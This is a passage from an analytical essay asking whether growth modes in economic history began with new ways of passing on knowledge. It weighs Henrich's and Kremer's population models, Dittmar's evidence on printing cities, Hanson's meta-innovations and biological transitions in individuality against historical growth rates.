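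The foraging mode fits less well. With b at 2% and a 25-year cycle, a doubling time of 250,000 years requires a loss of 1.954%, while a loss of 1.961% would stop growth altogether. Nothing in the model would keep a society this close to zero growth for two million years. Assuming that foragers added far less than 2% per generation avoids this coincidence, but then even perfect copying could not have brought them up to the farming rate unless they also started discovering more.

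The result for a one-year cycle also depends on people still adding 2% per cycle when the cycle is 25 times shorter. If they make discoveries at a steady pace, 2% per generation is only about 0.08% per year. A copying loss of 0.5% every year would far exceed this gain, so knowledge would halve about every 165 years. Faster copying helps only if each round brings new discoveries, for instance because a technique reaches people who try it on different soils or materials.

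The most important assumption is that gains are proportional to existing knowledge. If each generation instead added a fixed amount, say 2 units, knowledge would level off once losses equalled gains, at about 131 units with a loss of 1.5% per generation and about 398 units with a loss of 0.5%. A better channel would then triple the amount a society could eventually know and speed up growth on the way there, but the growth would not last.

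We might expect gains to rise with knowledge, since people make new techniques by combining old ones, and better techniques feed more people, who have more ideas. If Hanson is right that people use up easy ideas fast enough to roughly cancel this effect, growth within a mode would be steady, but the two effects have to stay balanced over many doublings. The model also assumes that world product rises in step with knowledge and that people forget all kinds of knowledge at the same rate. The second assumption is clearly false, since a simple skill can survive in a society that has forgotten a difficult one.

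### Why small populations lose skills

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that difficult skills also need larger populations. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), he argued that Tasmanian societies lost valuable skills over the next 8,000 years or so, probably including how to make bone tools, nets and cold-weather clothing. *Model 9*, a tutorial on his theory, explains how this could happen using the example of fishhooks, which are hard to make. In a small population, the few people who make them well may die or fail to pass on the skill. A larger population is likely to have somebody else who can carry it on.

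Henrich's model has N people in each generation, all of whom try to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. Two quantities describe how well they do:

- α is the copying loss, the amount by which a learner's most likely result falls short of the teacher's skill.
- β is the spread of the learners' results. The larger it is, the more likely it is that somebody does better than the teacher, by luck or by experiment.

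Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but the next generation copies only the best of them. Henrich assumed a distribution with a long upper tail, for which the best of N results lies on average β(ln N + 0.577) above the most likely one. The skill of the best person therefore changes in each generation by

β(ln N + 0.577) − α

Skill improves when this is positive, that is, when the population is larger than

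N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

When α/β is 7, the threshold is about 616 people. For an easier skill with a ratio of 5, it is about 83. A group of 300 people would therefore keep improving the easier skill while gradually losing the harder one. This matches the broad pattern Henrich saw in Tasmania, where some skills disappeared and others survived.

The formula also gives the inheritance view a second mechanism. A channel that makes copying more accurate reduces α, which lowers the number of people needed for a skill. Because α/β is in an exponent, small improvements have large effects, and each reduction of one in the ratio divides the threshold by about 2.7. Adding people has a much weaker effect on the rate of improvement, since each doubling of the population adds the same 0.69β per generation, whether from 600 to 1,200 or from 6 million to 12 million.

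The model is hard to test on a lost skill because nobody can measure the ratio for a skill that no one practises. For a population of 4,000, a common estimate for Tasmania before European settlement, it predicts the loss of any skill with a ratio above about 8.9, so one can always explain a loss by assuming a ratio higher than that. Like MacKay's model, it yields a fixed gain per generation, rather than a fixed percentage gain, when the population is constant.

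### The dispute over population size

In a 2009 paper in *Science*, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used Henrich's idea to try to explain why art, ornaments, musical instruments and more complex tools became common in western Eurasia about 45,000 years ago. Many of these had already appeared in southern Africa about 90,000 years ago and then disappeared. Some archaeologists had attributed the Eurasian shift, known as the Upper Palaeolithic transition, to a change in the human brain.

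Powell and his colleagues simulated many small groups whose members learned skills from each other and migrated between groups. High-skill and low-skill groups could coexist for long periods. How much skill a group kept depended on local population density and migration, because contact with other groups gave it more people to learn from. The researchers then estimated past population sizes from genetic data and found that densities in Europe at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic were similar to those in sub-Saharan Africa when the same kinds of behaviour first appeared there. Bentley and O'Brien (2012), in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, accepted this explanation over a cognitive one, arguing that the number of people and the connections between them mattered more than any change in how people thought.

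Hanson took the paper as an example of how an old growth mode could trigger a new one by reaching a certain level. In his blog post *Growth Mode Jump Example*, however, he doubted that the change had immediately made the human population grow faster. Faster growth was clear only with farming, more than 30,000 years later. Neither of the explanations he considered for this delay requires a new way to inherit knowledge. He asked whether exchanging farming innovations had needed an even higher population density, or whether people first had to accumulate enough technology.

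Other researchers rejected the link between population and skill. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology*, argued that evidence from hunter-gatherers does not support it, and that the environment best explains why some groups have more complex technology than others. People who face a greater risk of going hungry, for example, may need more specialised tools. In a separate critique that year, Krist Vaesen and others in the same group argued that Henrich's and Powell's models also rest on inappropriate assumptions, such as that learners copy the most skilled person available. If children mostly learn from their parents, the advantage of a large population is much smaller, because an exceptional toolmaker has few pupils.

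Henrich, Powell and several other researchers replied in the same year, arguing that models with different learning rules also link population to complexity. They also argued that the critics should have counted everyone who shares techniques, which may be far more people than one ethnic group if neighbouring groups trade and intermarry. They cited laboratory experiments and a study of fishing tools on Pacific islands, where larger populations had more kinds of tools.

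The reply is persuasive about what the theory predicts, but it makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists can rarely tell how many people learned from one another 45,000 years ago. The island populations have fairly clear boundaries, but most of the islanders farmed as well as fished, so they are an uncertain guide to Palaeolithic foragers. Population size therefore remains a possible but unproven cause of the Upper Palaeolithic transition.

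This dispute is awkward for the inheritance view whichever side is right. If Powell and his colleagues are right, people made their culture much more complex through contact and greater numbers, using the ways of passing on knowledge they already had. If their critics are right, there is little evidence that real societies ever faced the kind of threshold that a better way of passing on knowledge could lower.

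### Information tipping points and growth modes

Bentley and O'Brien come close to stating this view as a theory of history. They focus on how people store and communicate information, and treat all other features of cultural change as derived from this. They identify three tipping points, which they define as thresholds at which a tiny disturbance changes a system qualitatively and irreversibly, though perhaps not until much later.

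The first way to inherit knowledge is language, which let people store knowledge in one another's minds. Nobody had to know everything, as long as they knew whom to ask. The second is storage outside the brain, which began with objects such as paintings and ornaments and later included writing, mass media and the internet. The third is technology that can itself search, combine and manipulate accumulated information, including AI. On this view, such technology removes humans as the bottleneck in producing knowledge.

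*Broadening Ontologization Design* (Partridge, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to organise data, divides the sequence more finely, into brains, speech, writing, printing and computing. It does this to place computing in a longer history, and does not claim that each step made the economy grow faster.

The table compares Bentley and O'Brien's tipping points with Hanson's modes.

| Approximate date | Tipping point in information | New growth mode |
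|---|---|---|
| 2 million years ago | None | Foraging |
| 100,000 to 200,000 years ago | Language | None |
| 45,000 years ago | Storage outside the brain | None |
| 10,000 years ago | None | Farming |
| 200 years ago | None | Industry |
| Recent decades | Technology that manipulates information outside people | None so far |

None of the tipping points clearly coincides with the start of a growth mode. Bentley and O'Brien cite evidence from cemeteries that populations grew rapidly after people adopted farming, but they do not count farming as a tipping point. Separating writing and printing from other external storage would add two candidates. Printing is the more promising one because it came a few centuries before industry. Writing came thousands of years after farming began and did not start a new mode.

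### When cumulative culture and language began

The foraging mode might still fit if it began with cumulative culture (socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent) or with language. Bentley and O'Brien could date neither precisely. They reported estimates that language began 100,000 to 200,000 years ago, based on how much the world's languages differ, but also evidence that our ancestors could have been capable of complex communication by about 600,000 years ago.

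In 2024 the archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault looked for evidence of cumulative culture in stone tools. They counted the steps toolmakers used at sites covering the past 3.3 million years. To estimate how complex a technique could become without cumulative culture, they examined the tools of other primates and experiments in stone-working. The ancient techniques clearly exceeded that estimate only after about 600,000 years ago.

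In 2025, the linguist Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues used genetic evidence to estimate when the capacity for language arose. According to the genetic studies they reviewed, the populations of *Homo sapiens* first divided about 135,000 years ago. All their living descendants have language, so the capacity for it was probably present before the division. Otherwise it would have had to evolve separately in each branch.

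Hanson's foraging mode began about two million years ago. If the 2024 date is right, that was some 1.4 million years before toolmakers clearly depended on cumulative culture. Bentley and O'Brien likewise see no tipping point during the roughly 1.5 million years when people made Acheulean hand axes, large stone tools worked on both faces. Population growth doesn't seem to have accelerated later, either. By Hanson's estimates, it was slightly slower after 750,000 BC than before, although both of the new dates fall in the later period.

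The dates don't rule out an earlier start. Wood and fibre rarely survive, so people may have built up complex knowledge that left no trace in their stone tools. Miyagawa's argument gives only the latest date by which the capacity for language probably existed. The population estimates are also too sparse to show a temporary acceleration. But cumulative culture would have to be more than three times as old as the clearest evidence for it to have started the foraging mode.

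A supporter could reply that a channel may affect growth long after it opens, as Bentley and O'Brien's definition of a tipping point allows. Some delay is reasonable, since people have to learn to use a new channel and build up knowledge worth passing on. But if the delay can last hundreds of thousands of years, almost any acceleration will follow some new channel, so the order of events is no longer evidence that the channel caused the acceleration.

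## The view that farming and industry made better use of existing channels

Hanson explains farming and industry, the two best-documented accelerations, without appealing to any new way to store or copy knowledge. He thinks people began exchanging knowledge with more people and over longer distances, through channels that had existed for thousands of years. If he is right, growth modes can begin without a new inheritance system, and the proposed definition fails in the two cases that matter most for economic history.

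### Hanson's four causes

In his 2022 blog post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson uses the term "meta-innovation" for improvements in how people try new things and spread the ones that work. Ordinary innovation adds up to steady growth, but meta-innovation has come in at least four large lumps. He thinks all four improved the spread of innovations more than their creation.

| Start of | Growth rate multiplied by | Hanson's proposed cause | How sure he is | New inheritance system? |
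|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Infinity, since it rose from zero | Natural selection, with reproduction spreading useful changes | "clearly" | Yes |
| Foraging | 120 | Culture, once our ancestors could copy one another well enough | "somewhat clearly" | Yes |
| Farming | 240 | Denser, settled populations that joined into one network of long-distance travel, trade and conquest | "plausibly, though hardly surely" | No |
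| Industry | 60 | Networks of European experts who shared techniques through mathematics and Latin | Least certain of the four | No |

Natural selection works on genes, and culture passes on behaviour outside the genes, so both of the older causes opened a new inheritance system. The two later causes, trade routes and correspondence among Europe's experts, did not. Trade routes carry people who talk, along with their goods and seeds, but store nothing themselves. The experts wrote to each other in a language about two thousand years old, and writing itself was older. Mathematical notation is the closest thing to a new channel, but it is a kind of writing, and people copy it like any other text.

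Contact between groups brings together improvements in knowledge that arose in different places, roughly as sex does for genes in MacKay's model, without adding a new store. Henrich's formula suggests how large the effect could be. For a difficult skill with an α/β of 10, the best person's skill in an isolated group of 500 people falls by about 3.2β per generation. If a hundred such groups start to learn from one another, it rises by about 1.4β per generation, even though nobody copies more accurately.

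A slow rise in population density could also have increased contact abruptly. If links between settlements form at random, nearly all settlements stay in small, separate clusters as long as the average settlement has less than one link. Soon after the average passes one, a large share of them join a single cluster. Hanson describes such a change, from a disconnected network to a fully connected one, but gives no date or archaeological evidence for it. This is a serious gap because his explanation of farming depends on when the change happened.

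Hanson describes the industrial case more fully in another post, *A History Of Foom*. He argues that the first burst of productivity came in agriculture and had little to do with machines. Farmers who were amateur scientists ran many small trials and reported the results, through journals and meetings, to others who grew similar crops in similar conditions. Networks of this kind later spread improvements to machines even faster, because machines depend less on local conditions than crops do, and people can use a better machine without learning how to build it. These networks needed the printing press for their journals, but the press was about three centuries old by then, and Hanson sees the networks as the new development.

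### More people, more ideas

A reader commented under *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* that spreading innovations and creating them are hard to separate, because copying produces new variants. A simpler explanation of growth focuses on creation and doesn't require new channels or networks. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer started from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it, and assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

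In his simplest model, output is

Y = A × p^c

where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent c is less than 1 because more people have to share the same land. Income per head is therefore A × p^(c−1). In a Malthusian economy, income per head stays near a fixed level, so population rises with technology. If c is two thirds, population grows three times as fast as technology. Kremer then sets the growth rate of technology at g × p, where g measures how inventive each person is. This gives a population growth rate of

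g × p / (1 − c)

The growth rate is proportional to population, so each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, population becomes infinite after 2,000. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a curve of this kind and, presumably as a joke, predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. But the growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Kremer's full model allows for such a slowdown, because once technology improves faster than people can multiply, incomes rise, and richer people have fewer children.

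Kremer tested the prediction on estimates for 37 periods since one million BCE. As he expected, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher, but the relation fits early farming poorly. In his data, growth rose fifteenfold, from 0.0045% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE to 0.069% between 4000 and 3000 BCE, while the population at the start of each period rose only from 4 million to 7 million. For the 14 million people alive in 3000 BCE, the fitted relation gives growth of about 0.007% a year, roughly a ninth of the estimated rate over the next thousand years. Errors this small are almost invisible on a graph that runs up to 2% a year. The early estimates may be wrong, but if they are roughly right, something besides the number of people sped up growth after farming began. Kremer suggests the settlement of new land as one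 possibility.

His other test compares five regions that rising seas separated around the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the regions with more land, and so presumably larger initial populations, had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, where the inhabitants had died out. A random ranking would produce this order once in 120 times. The result supports the idea that larger populations develop technology faster, though the sample is small and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available. The result is also consistent with new channels having mattered, since people invented writing only in the Old World and the Americas.

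David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), applies the same kind of feedback to world product. In one example, one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produce one unit of output. If investment doubles everything except technology, output doubles, as if there were now two copies of the economy. If investment doubles technology as well, each copy becomes twice as productive and output quadruples. That pays for four times the investment, which adds 4 units to each input instead of 1, raising it from 2 to 6. Output then grows ninefold, from 4 to 36. Growth can therefore speed up without any change in how people store or copy ideas.

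On a graph with suitable scales, farming and industry look like what Roodman calls "gentle ripples on a long-term climb." His own statistical test doesn't fully support this. He added random shocks to the model, fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated what might follow. World product in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. When he repeated this for later dates, the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while those since 1990 were unusually low. Feedback alone therefore predicts too little growth in the nineteenth century and too much in recent decades.

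The test can't show whether farming broke with foraging, because Roodman's data begin in 10,000 BCE. He chose that date partly because earlier figures are so conjectural and partly to leave out the time before language. He calls language the "first new, arbitrarily expressive medium on Earth since DNA." His smooth curve therefore starts after what he considers a fundamental change in how people pass on ideas. Population feedback may describe growth after such a change without explaining how the change came about.

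Growth can also speed up as people combine existing inventions. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes models in which people occasionally combine random sets of artefacts and notice which combinations are useful. Ten artefacts make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The number of possible combinations therefore grows much faster than the number of artefacts, and slow progress eventually turns into rapid growth. These models imply that an industrial revolution was inevitable somewhere at some time, but they don't explain why it began in eighteenth-century Britain.

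### The dates

If new channels start growth modes, growth should rise after the arrival of writing, printing and computing. Farming and industry should also each follow a new channel. The table compares the dates of these developments with Kremer's figures for annual world population growth.

| Event | Approximate date | Possible new channel | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 8000 BCE | Domesticated seed, if it counts | 0.003% (25,000–10,000 BCE) | 0.0045% (10,000–5000 BCE), then 0.034% (5000–4000 BCE) |
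| Writing | 3200 BCE | Written texts | 0.069% (4000–3000 BCE) | 0.066% (3000–2000 BCE) |
| Printing in Europe | 1450 | Printed texts | 0.19% (1400–1500) | 0.25% (1500–1600) |
| Industry | Late 1700s | None | 0.33% (1700–1750) | 0.58% (1800–1850) |
| Electronic computing | 1940s | Digital data | 1.1% (1930–1940) | 1.8% (1950–1960) |

Writing is the clearest case where the channel view fails. On these figures, growth had reached the usual farming rate before anyone could write, and it then stayed level for two thousand years. It doubled after 1000 BCE, as alphabets spread around the Mediterranean, but fell back after 200 BCE even though people kept using them. Hanson's chronology fits the channel view slightly better. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects growth to have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until it was close to full farming speed about 5,000 years ago. Writing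 appeared around then, but the acceleration was already ending.

Population growth rose in the century after printing reached Europe, but Kremer's relation between population and growth predicts almost the same rise, from 0.18% to 0.22%, simply because there were more people. Growth then fell to zero between 1600 and 1650, when war devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty collapsed in China.

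For the last two rows, population is a poor guide to the economy. Industry also raised income per head, which Kremer estimates grew 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2% at the end. Population grew faster in the 1950s mostly because death rates fell, and there were far too few computers to have caused the change. World product is the better measure for this period. By Roodman's figures, it took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, which is no faster than the usual pace of the industrial mode. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which analyzed the same long-run data that Hanson used, also found that growth over the last half-century had fallen well behind the long-term trend of acceleration.

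Hanson added a similar observation to his 2022 post, listing sex, language, writing, and electronic computing and communication as changes that look important but did not seem to alter the growth rate when they appeared. Only writing and computing appeared when the record was detailed enough to test this claim. His figures for growth before humans rest on the size of the largest animal brains over the last half billion years, and sex is far older than that, so there is no earlier growth rate to compare. For language, the population estimates are too sparse to show much.

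A commenter on *The Weak Inside View*, a post about Hanson's method, disputed such lists, saying that tools, sex and writing did raise growth rates and that the changes only look flat beside modern growth. This cannot fully explain the case of writing, because Kremer's figures show no rise even by the standards of the time. Writing could still have had a local effect. If a tenth of the world's people lived in societies that could write, and growth in those societies doubled, world growth would have risen from 0.066% to about 0.072% a year. After a thousand years, there would have been about 29 million people instead of 27 million. Estimates for 2000 BCE are too imprecise to show that difference, but an effect that small would not have been a new growth mode for the world economy anyway.

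The order of events may even suggest that growth leads to new channels. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky argues that farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then records of debts, and then writing. He also doubts that, before writing, a hundred times as many people could accumulate a hundred times as much useful thought. His doubt counts against Kremer's model, in which every idea reaches everyone. But if writing did remove this limit on accumulating ideas, growth should have risen afterwards, and it did not.

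### Printing and the growth of cities

Printing has the best evidence of any channel in the table, because historians know which cities had a press and when. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, used this to look for effects that national figures might miss. He identified 205 European cities where printers set up presses between 1450 and 1500, a period in which book prices fell by two thirds. Among cities with population estimates, he then compared the later population growth of those with presses and those without.

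Cities with early presses had grown no faster than others before 1500. Over the following century, they grew about 0.19 log points more, after Dittmar controlled for their size, location, institutions and other features. This means a printing city ended the century about 21% larger than it would have been without the advantage. Dittmar gives the same estimate, 21 percentage points, in VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change*, where average city growth was about 30 percentage points.

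But printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg developed the press. Casting metal type was a trade secret, and most early printers had trained in Mainz or learned from someone who had, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press whatever their prospects. Distance from Mainz predicted growth from 1500 to 1600, but not growth before printing. Dittmar found no significant effect when he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead.

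Dittmar reports in the paper's abstract that printing cities grew "60% faster" than similar cities. His estimate from the distance method is 0.58 log points, which makes a city about 79% larger (he gives 78 percentage points). This estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.29 and a 95% interval that runs from almost no effect to a city three times as large. In a smaller sample with better records, the advantage also came mainly from 16 ports with presses, while inland cities gained little. Dittmar attributes this to merchants learning arithmetic and bookkeeping from printed manuals, skills they could use most in ports because ports had the most trade.

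These cities could grow faster without the world economy growing faster. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so cities grew by drawing migrants from elsewhere, which did not add to Europe's population. Total output also rose if migrants earned more in the city, but the printing cities in Dittmar's comparison had only about 3.2 million people in 1500, less than 1% of the world's population. Even on his highest estimate, printing added roughly 2 million people to them by 1600, or a third of 1% of the people then alive. Dittmar himself reports that economists have found no effect of printing on productivity or income per head for whole economies.

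The gain also looks more like a one-time increase than a permanently higher growth rate. Dittmar estimates that early printing cities had an advantage of 0.19 log points by 1600, 0.26 by 1700 and 0.30 by 1800, so nearly two thirds of it came in the first century. A new growth mode would have kept widening the gap at the same pace or faster. Some of the slowdown came from the wars of religion, which printing had helped cause by spreading Reformation ideas.

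The press also carried little of the knowledge that industry needed. Dittmar notes that industrial techniques spread mainly when skilled workers moved. Printing itself spread this way. The first known printed instructions for making movable type appeared in 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg's invention.

### Long lags and missing conditions

Farming gives some support to the reply that new channels take a long time to affect growth. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Human transition from foraging to farming was a gradual co-evolution* (2013), the economist Samuel Bowles found that the earliest farmers produced fewer calories per hour of work than foragers. It took millennia of slow change for farmers to gain the advantages that let them displace foragers.

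However, archaeologists can trace what changed during farming's delay. Crops improved, settlements grew, and private property probably developed along with farming, as a model by Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi suggests. The delay after printing is harder to explain. Most of the fall in book prices came by 1500, and printing technology then changed little until 1800. If cheap copying of texts was enough to start a growth mode, we would expect the effect well before the late eighteenth century.

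The channel view can instead hold that a new channel makes faster growth possible but does not guarantee it. Hanson similarly considers the changes on his list plausible enabling factors that were not sufficient on their own. The preliminary paper *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar 2019) supports this view of printing. After the press spread, professors' salaries rose relative to those of skilled workers, most of all in science. Scientific activity and invention also began to grow, particularly in cities that combined printing with universities and political competition. Before printing, universities and political competition had given science only limited support. Printing may therefore have helped create the expert networks that Hanson credits for industry.

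If a growth mode needs a channel and several other conditions, it begins when the last of these is in place, which may be long after the channel opens. China had printed books by the ninth century, about 900 years before industry took off in Britain. A necessary channel still has to open before the mode begins, so writing, which came after farming, can't have been necessary for it.

### Seed as the farmers' channel

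Domesticated seed is the channel view's best candidate for explaining farming, because it appeared at the right time. Hanson makes the strongest case for it in *A History Of Foom*, although he does not describe seed as a new inheritance system. He points out that seeds and livestock contain farmers' improvements, so other farmers can acquire those improvements without copying anyone's behaviour in detail. Many varieties also grow well in a wide range of places. Once long-distance trade routes existed, farmers could accumulate one another's improvements much faster than foragers could.

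Even if seed counts as a new channel because it was new to farmers, Hanson's account treats the trade routes as decisive, because innovations accumulated quickly only once seed could travel. A useful new species was evidently not enough to start a new growth mode. People domesticated the dog thousands of years before farming, and dogs pass on the results of human selection just as wheat does, but the population estimates show no new growth mode at that time.

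The reply has a further problem if it rests on the idea that objects can carry innovations to people who don't understand them. Hanson says this of machines too, so industry would also have a new channel of its own. But tools older than farming, such as spear throwers, also work for people who could not have made them, so this channel existed before either farming or industry. Seed differs from a spear thrower or a steam engine because it reproduces. Farming has a new channel only if the definition is read to stress this difference, and industry then has none.

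### Whether the definition can be refuted

The longer the lag allowed between a new channel and an acceleration, the more likely a match is to be a coincidence. Suppose the new channels of the past 5,200 years are writing, printing and computing. If the limit is 350 years, just long enough for printing to count as the start of industry, about 15% of that time falls within the limit after a new channel. An acceleration at a random date would therefore seem to confirm the definition about one time in seven. The share rises to 30% with a limit of 1,000 years and to 100% with 5,000. Adding alphabets, the telegraph and the telephone to the list would raise the first two shares.

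A definition of growth modes that sets no limit on the lag has a weakness similar to one that a commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* described in fitting curves to economic history. If a theory specifies only that the data follow some curve plus an error, and not the size or kind of error to expect, every curve fits.

Setting in advance the list of channels and the longest allowed lag between a new channel and faster growth would make the definition testable. With a limit of 350 years, printing passes narrowly. Writing fails because growth did not accelerate within 350 years of it, and farming fails unless seed counts as a channel. A limit of about 5,000 years would be long enough to connect writing with industry, but it would also allow any acceleration since writing began.

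A better test is whether places that used a new channel earlier or more heavily also accelerated earlier. Dittmar compares cities in this way for printing, and his count of early presses allows a rough comparison of countries. By 1500, 56 of Italy's 406 historic cities and 40 of Germany's 245 had presses, but only 3 of England's 165 did. Industry nevertheless began in Britain. Early presses may be a poor measure of how much people were reading by 1750, however, and Dittmar cites a 2008 study by Jörg Baten and Jan Luiten van Zanden that found an association between countries' book production and estimated wages. The association is evidence that printing mattered, but not that it started the industrial mode.

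If computing took as long to affect growth as printing supposedly did, its new growth mode would not be due until about 2275. Allowing such a long lag would mean that nobody could treat the absence of a new mode as evidence against the definition before then.

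## The view that major transitions create new collectives

The inheritance definition covers only one of the two themes in Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's theory. The other is that units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Many biologists think this change, called a transition in individuality, is what the major transitions have in common, and they would drop from the list any event that changed only how organisms handle information. If they are right, an economist who borrows from biology should look for new collectives instead of new channels of inheritance, and the flat growth after the invention of writing would no longer count against the analogy.

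### How separate units become one

Honeybee colonies differ from one another, found daughter colonies, and pass on their characteristics through the queen, so natural selection can act on whole colonies as well as on individual bees. Each bee consists of cells, and each cell contains mitochondria with the remains of bacterial DNA. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares this arrangement to a set of Russian dolls. Selection can act at every level, though the higher levels usually restrict how freely the lower ones evolve.

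Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, their host was most likely an archaeon, another kind of cell without a nucleus. Many of the bacteria's genes have since moved into the host's nucleus, so a mitochondrion cannot leave and multiply by itself. The cells of an animal, by contrast, all descend from one fertilised egg.

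In 1997 the biologist David Queller named these two routes egalitarian, for unions of unrelated partners, and fraternal, for unions of relatives. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* places the eukaryotic cell in the egalitarian group, and multicellular organisms and insect colonies in the fraternal group. The parts cooperate for different reasons in each group. A skin cell has no descendants in the next generation, but the egg and sperm cells carry copies of the same genes. A mitochondrion has no close kin in the nucleus, so it benefits from helping its host mainly because the two reproduce together. Conflict can still break out in either kind. Cancer cells multiply at the expense of the body, even though they are close relatives of the cells around them.

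Rainey distinguishes transitions that changed only how organisms store and transmit information from those that also produced a new unit of selection, a whole that varies, reproduces and has offspring that resemble it. He thinks it is difficult, though not impossible, to argue that humans have gone through a transition in individuality. He also thinks it very unlikely that they will ever form societies like beehives.

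Selection among collectives can't explain how collectives first came to reproduce, because such selection requires collectives that already reproduce. Sometimes existing genes make reproduction possible. In snowflake yeast, which grows in branching clusters, genes for cell death help branches break off and start new clusters. Rainey suggests that in other cases the environment at first causes collectives to reproduce. He imagines a pond where bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. Each reed holds a separate mat of cells. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat may settle on the empty reed and found a new one. The mats now vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, though no cell has evolved any ability to build them.

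Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested this idea in an experiment that Rainey reports. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which were identical apart from their colour markers. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an equal mixture and started two new ones from each, using about 100 cells for each new community. After 35 rounds, the communities still contained both colours. When they chose the 30 communities at random instead, the green cells, which grew slightly faster, took over every well. Selection among groups had therefore overcome competition within them. The communities had not become organisms, because the experimenters still did all the copying, but Rainey expects that selection would eventually favour cells that kept the mixture stable by themselves.

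### A list of mixed kinds

If only new units of selection count as major transitions, the list becomes much shorter. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* gives four uncontroversial cases: the first protocells, the eukaryotic cell, multicellularity, and insect colonies with non-reproductive castes. Sex and language no longer count. Neither does the genetic code, because it changed how cells used information without joining them into anything larger. The biologists Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson criticized the original list in the title of their 2011 chapter, *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*.

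This criticism is serious for the inheritance definition of growth modes because its closest biological precedents, the origins of DNA and language, are among the events that a stricter list would exclude. The definition could still be useful in economics, but what most of the transitions have in common would no longer support it.

Szathmáry answered in 2015 by keeping two dimensions, informational systems and individuality. He also described how selection's role changes during a transition. At first, belonging to a good group only helps the members reproduce, and the groups themselves count as reproducing units only later. His answer clarifies what each transition involved, but the list still isn't uniform, because an event can rank high on one dimension and low on the other. Language remains on his list even though he doubts that human groups last long enough to become units in a purely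 biological sense.

The two dimensions may still be causally connected. Walker, Cisneros and Davies (2012), in *Evolutionary Transitions and Top-Down Causation*, use the example of cells that can switch genes on and off and pass the settings to their daughters. N such genes have 2^N possible settings, or about a million for 20 genes. Cells with the same DNA can therefore specialise, which multicellular bodies require. But many single-celled species can also take several forms and have never become multicellular. Walker and colleagues conclude that a new way to store information can make a new level of organisation possible but is not enough to bring it about.

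### Collectives in economic history

Turney explains each of seven changes in human history by fusion, the joining of separate things into a new whole, and by cooperation among the parts. He takes the changes from a sociology textbook by Patrick Nolan and Gerhard Lenski, who classify societies by the main technology that supports them.

For Turney, farming involved fusion in two senses. Settlements grew, which allowed people to specialise as butchers, bead makers or toolmakers, who had to cooperate because they depended on one another's products. People and crops also became symbiotic. But Robin, Denton and colleagues (2021) point out in *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information* that if every partnership in which species cannot live without each other counts as a major transition, there have been thousands. Some ants also grow fungus in gardens. Something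 besides symbiosis must explain why human farming began a growth mode.

Fusion is more convincing as an explanation of industry. Before 1760, an English family with a spinning wheel and a loom could make cloth at home. Steam-powered mills made it much more efficiently, but they depended on coal mines, ironworks and engine builders. English iron production rose from 68,000 tons in 1788 to 1.6 million in 1845, doubling about every 12.5 years. New forms of dependence are easy to identify in this period, but it is hard to identify the new channel of inheritance that the inheritance view requires.

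However, the biological criterion concerns reproduction, and these families lost their independence only as producers. Mill workers still had children independently of the mill. Companies sometimes split, as Turney notes, but a mill does not regularly produce daughter mills that inherit its methods. If dependence in production is enough to meet the criterion, then industry meets it, but the transition has no clear starting date, because specialisation had been increasing since the first farming villages.

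The table compares Turney's seven changes with the growth rates discussed earlier. The percentages are Kremer's figures for annual world population growth.

| Change | Approximate date | New whole | Growth around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of plants | 10,000–8000 BCE | Larger settlements; people with crops | 0.003% before 10,000 BCE, then 0.0045% until 5000 BCE |
| Domestication of animals | About the same time | Larger herding societies; people with herds | As above |
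| Copper and bronze tools | 4000 BCE | Large societies with rulers and administrators | 0.034% in the millennium before, 0.069% in the one after |
| Plough | 3000 BCE | More complex societies, fed by a surplus | 0.069% before, 0.066% after |
| Iron tools | 1200 BCE | Still larger and more unequal societies | Doubled after 1000 BCE, fell back after 200 BCE |
| Fossil fuels | 1800 | Factories that depend on mines and ironworks | 0.33% in 1700–1750, 0.58% in 1800–1850 |
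| Information technology | Recent decades | Economies based mainly on services and information | World product grew no faster than usual for the industrial mode |

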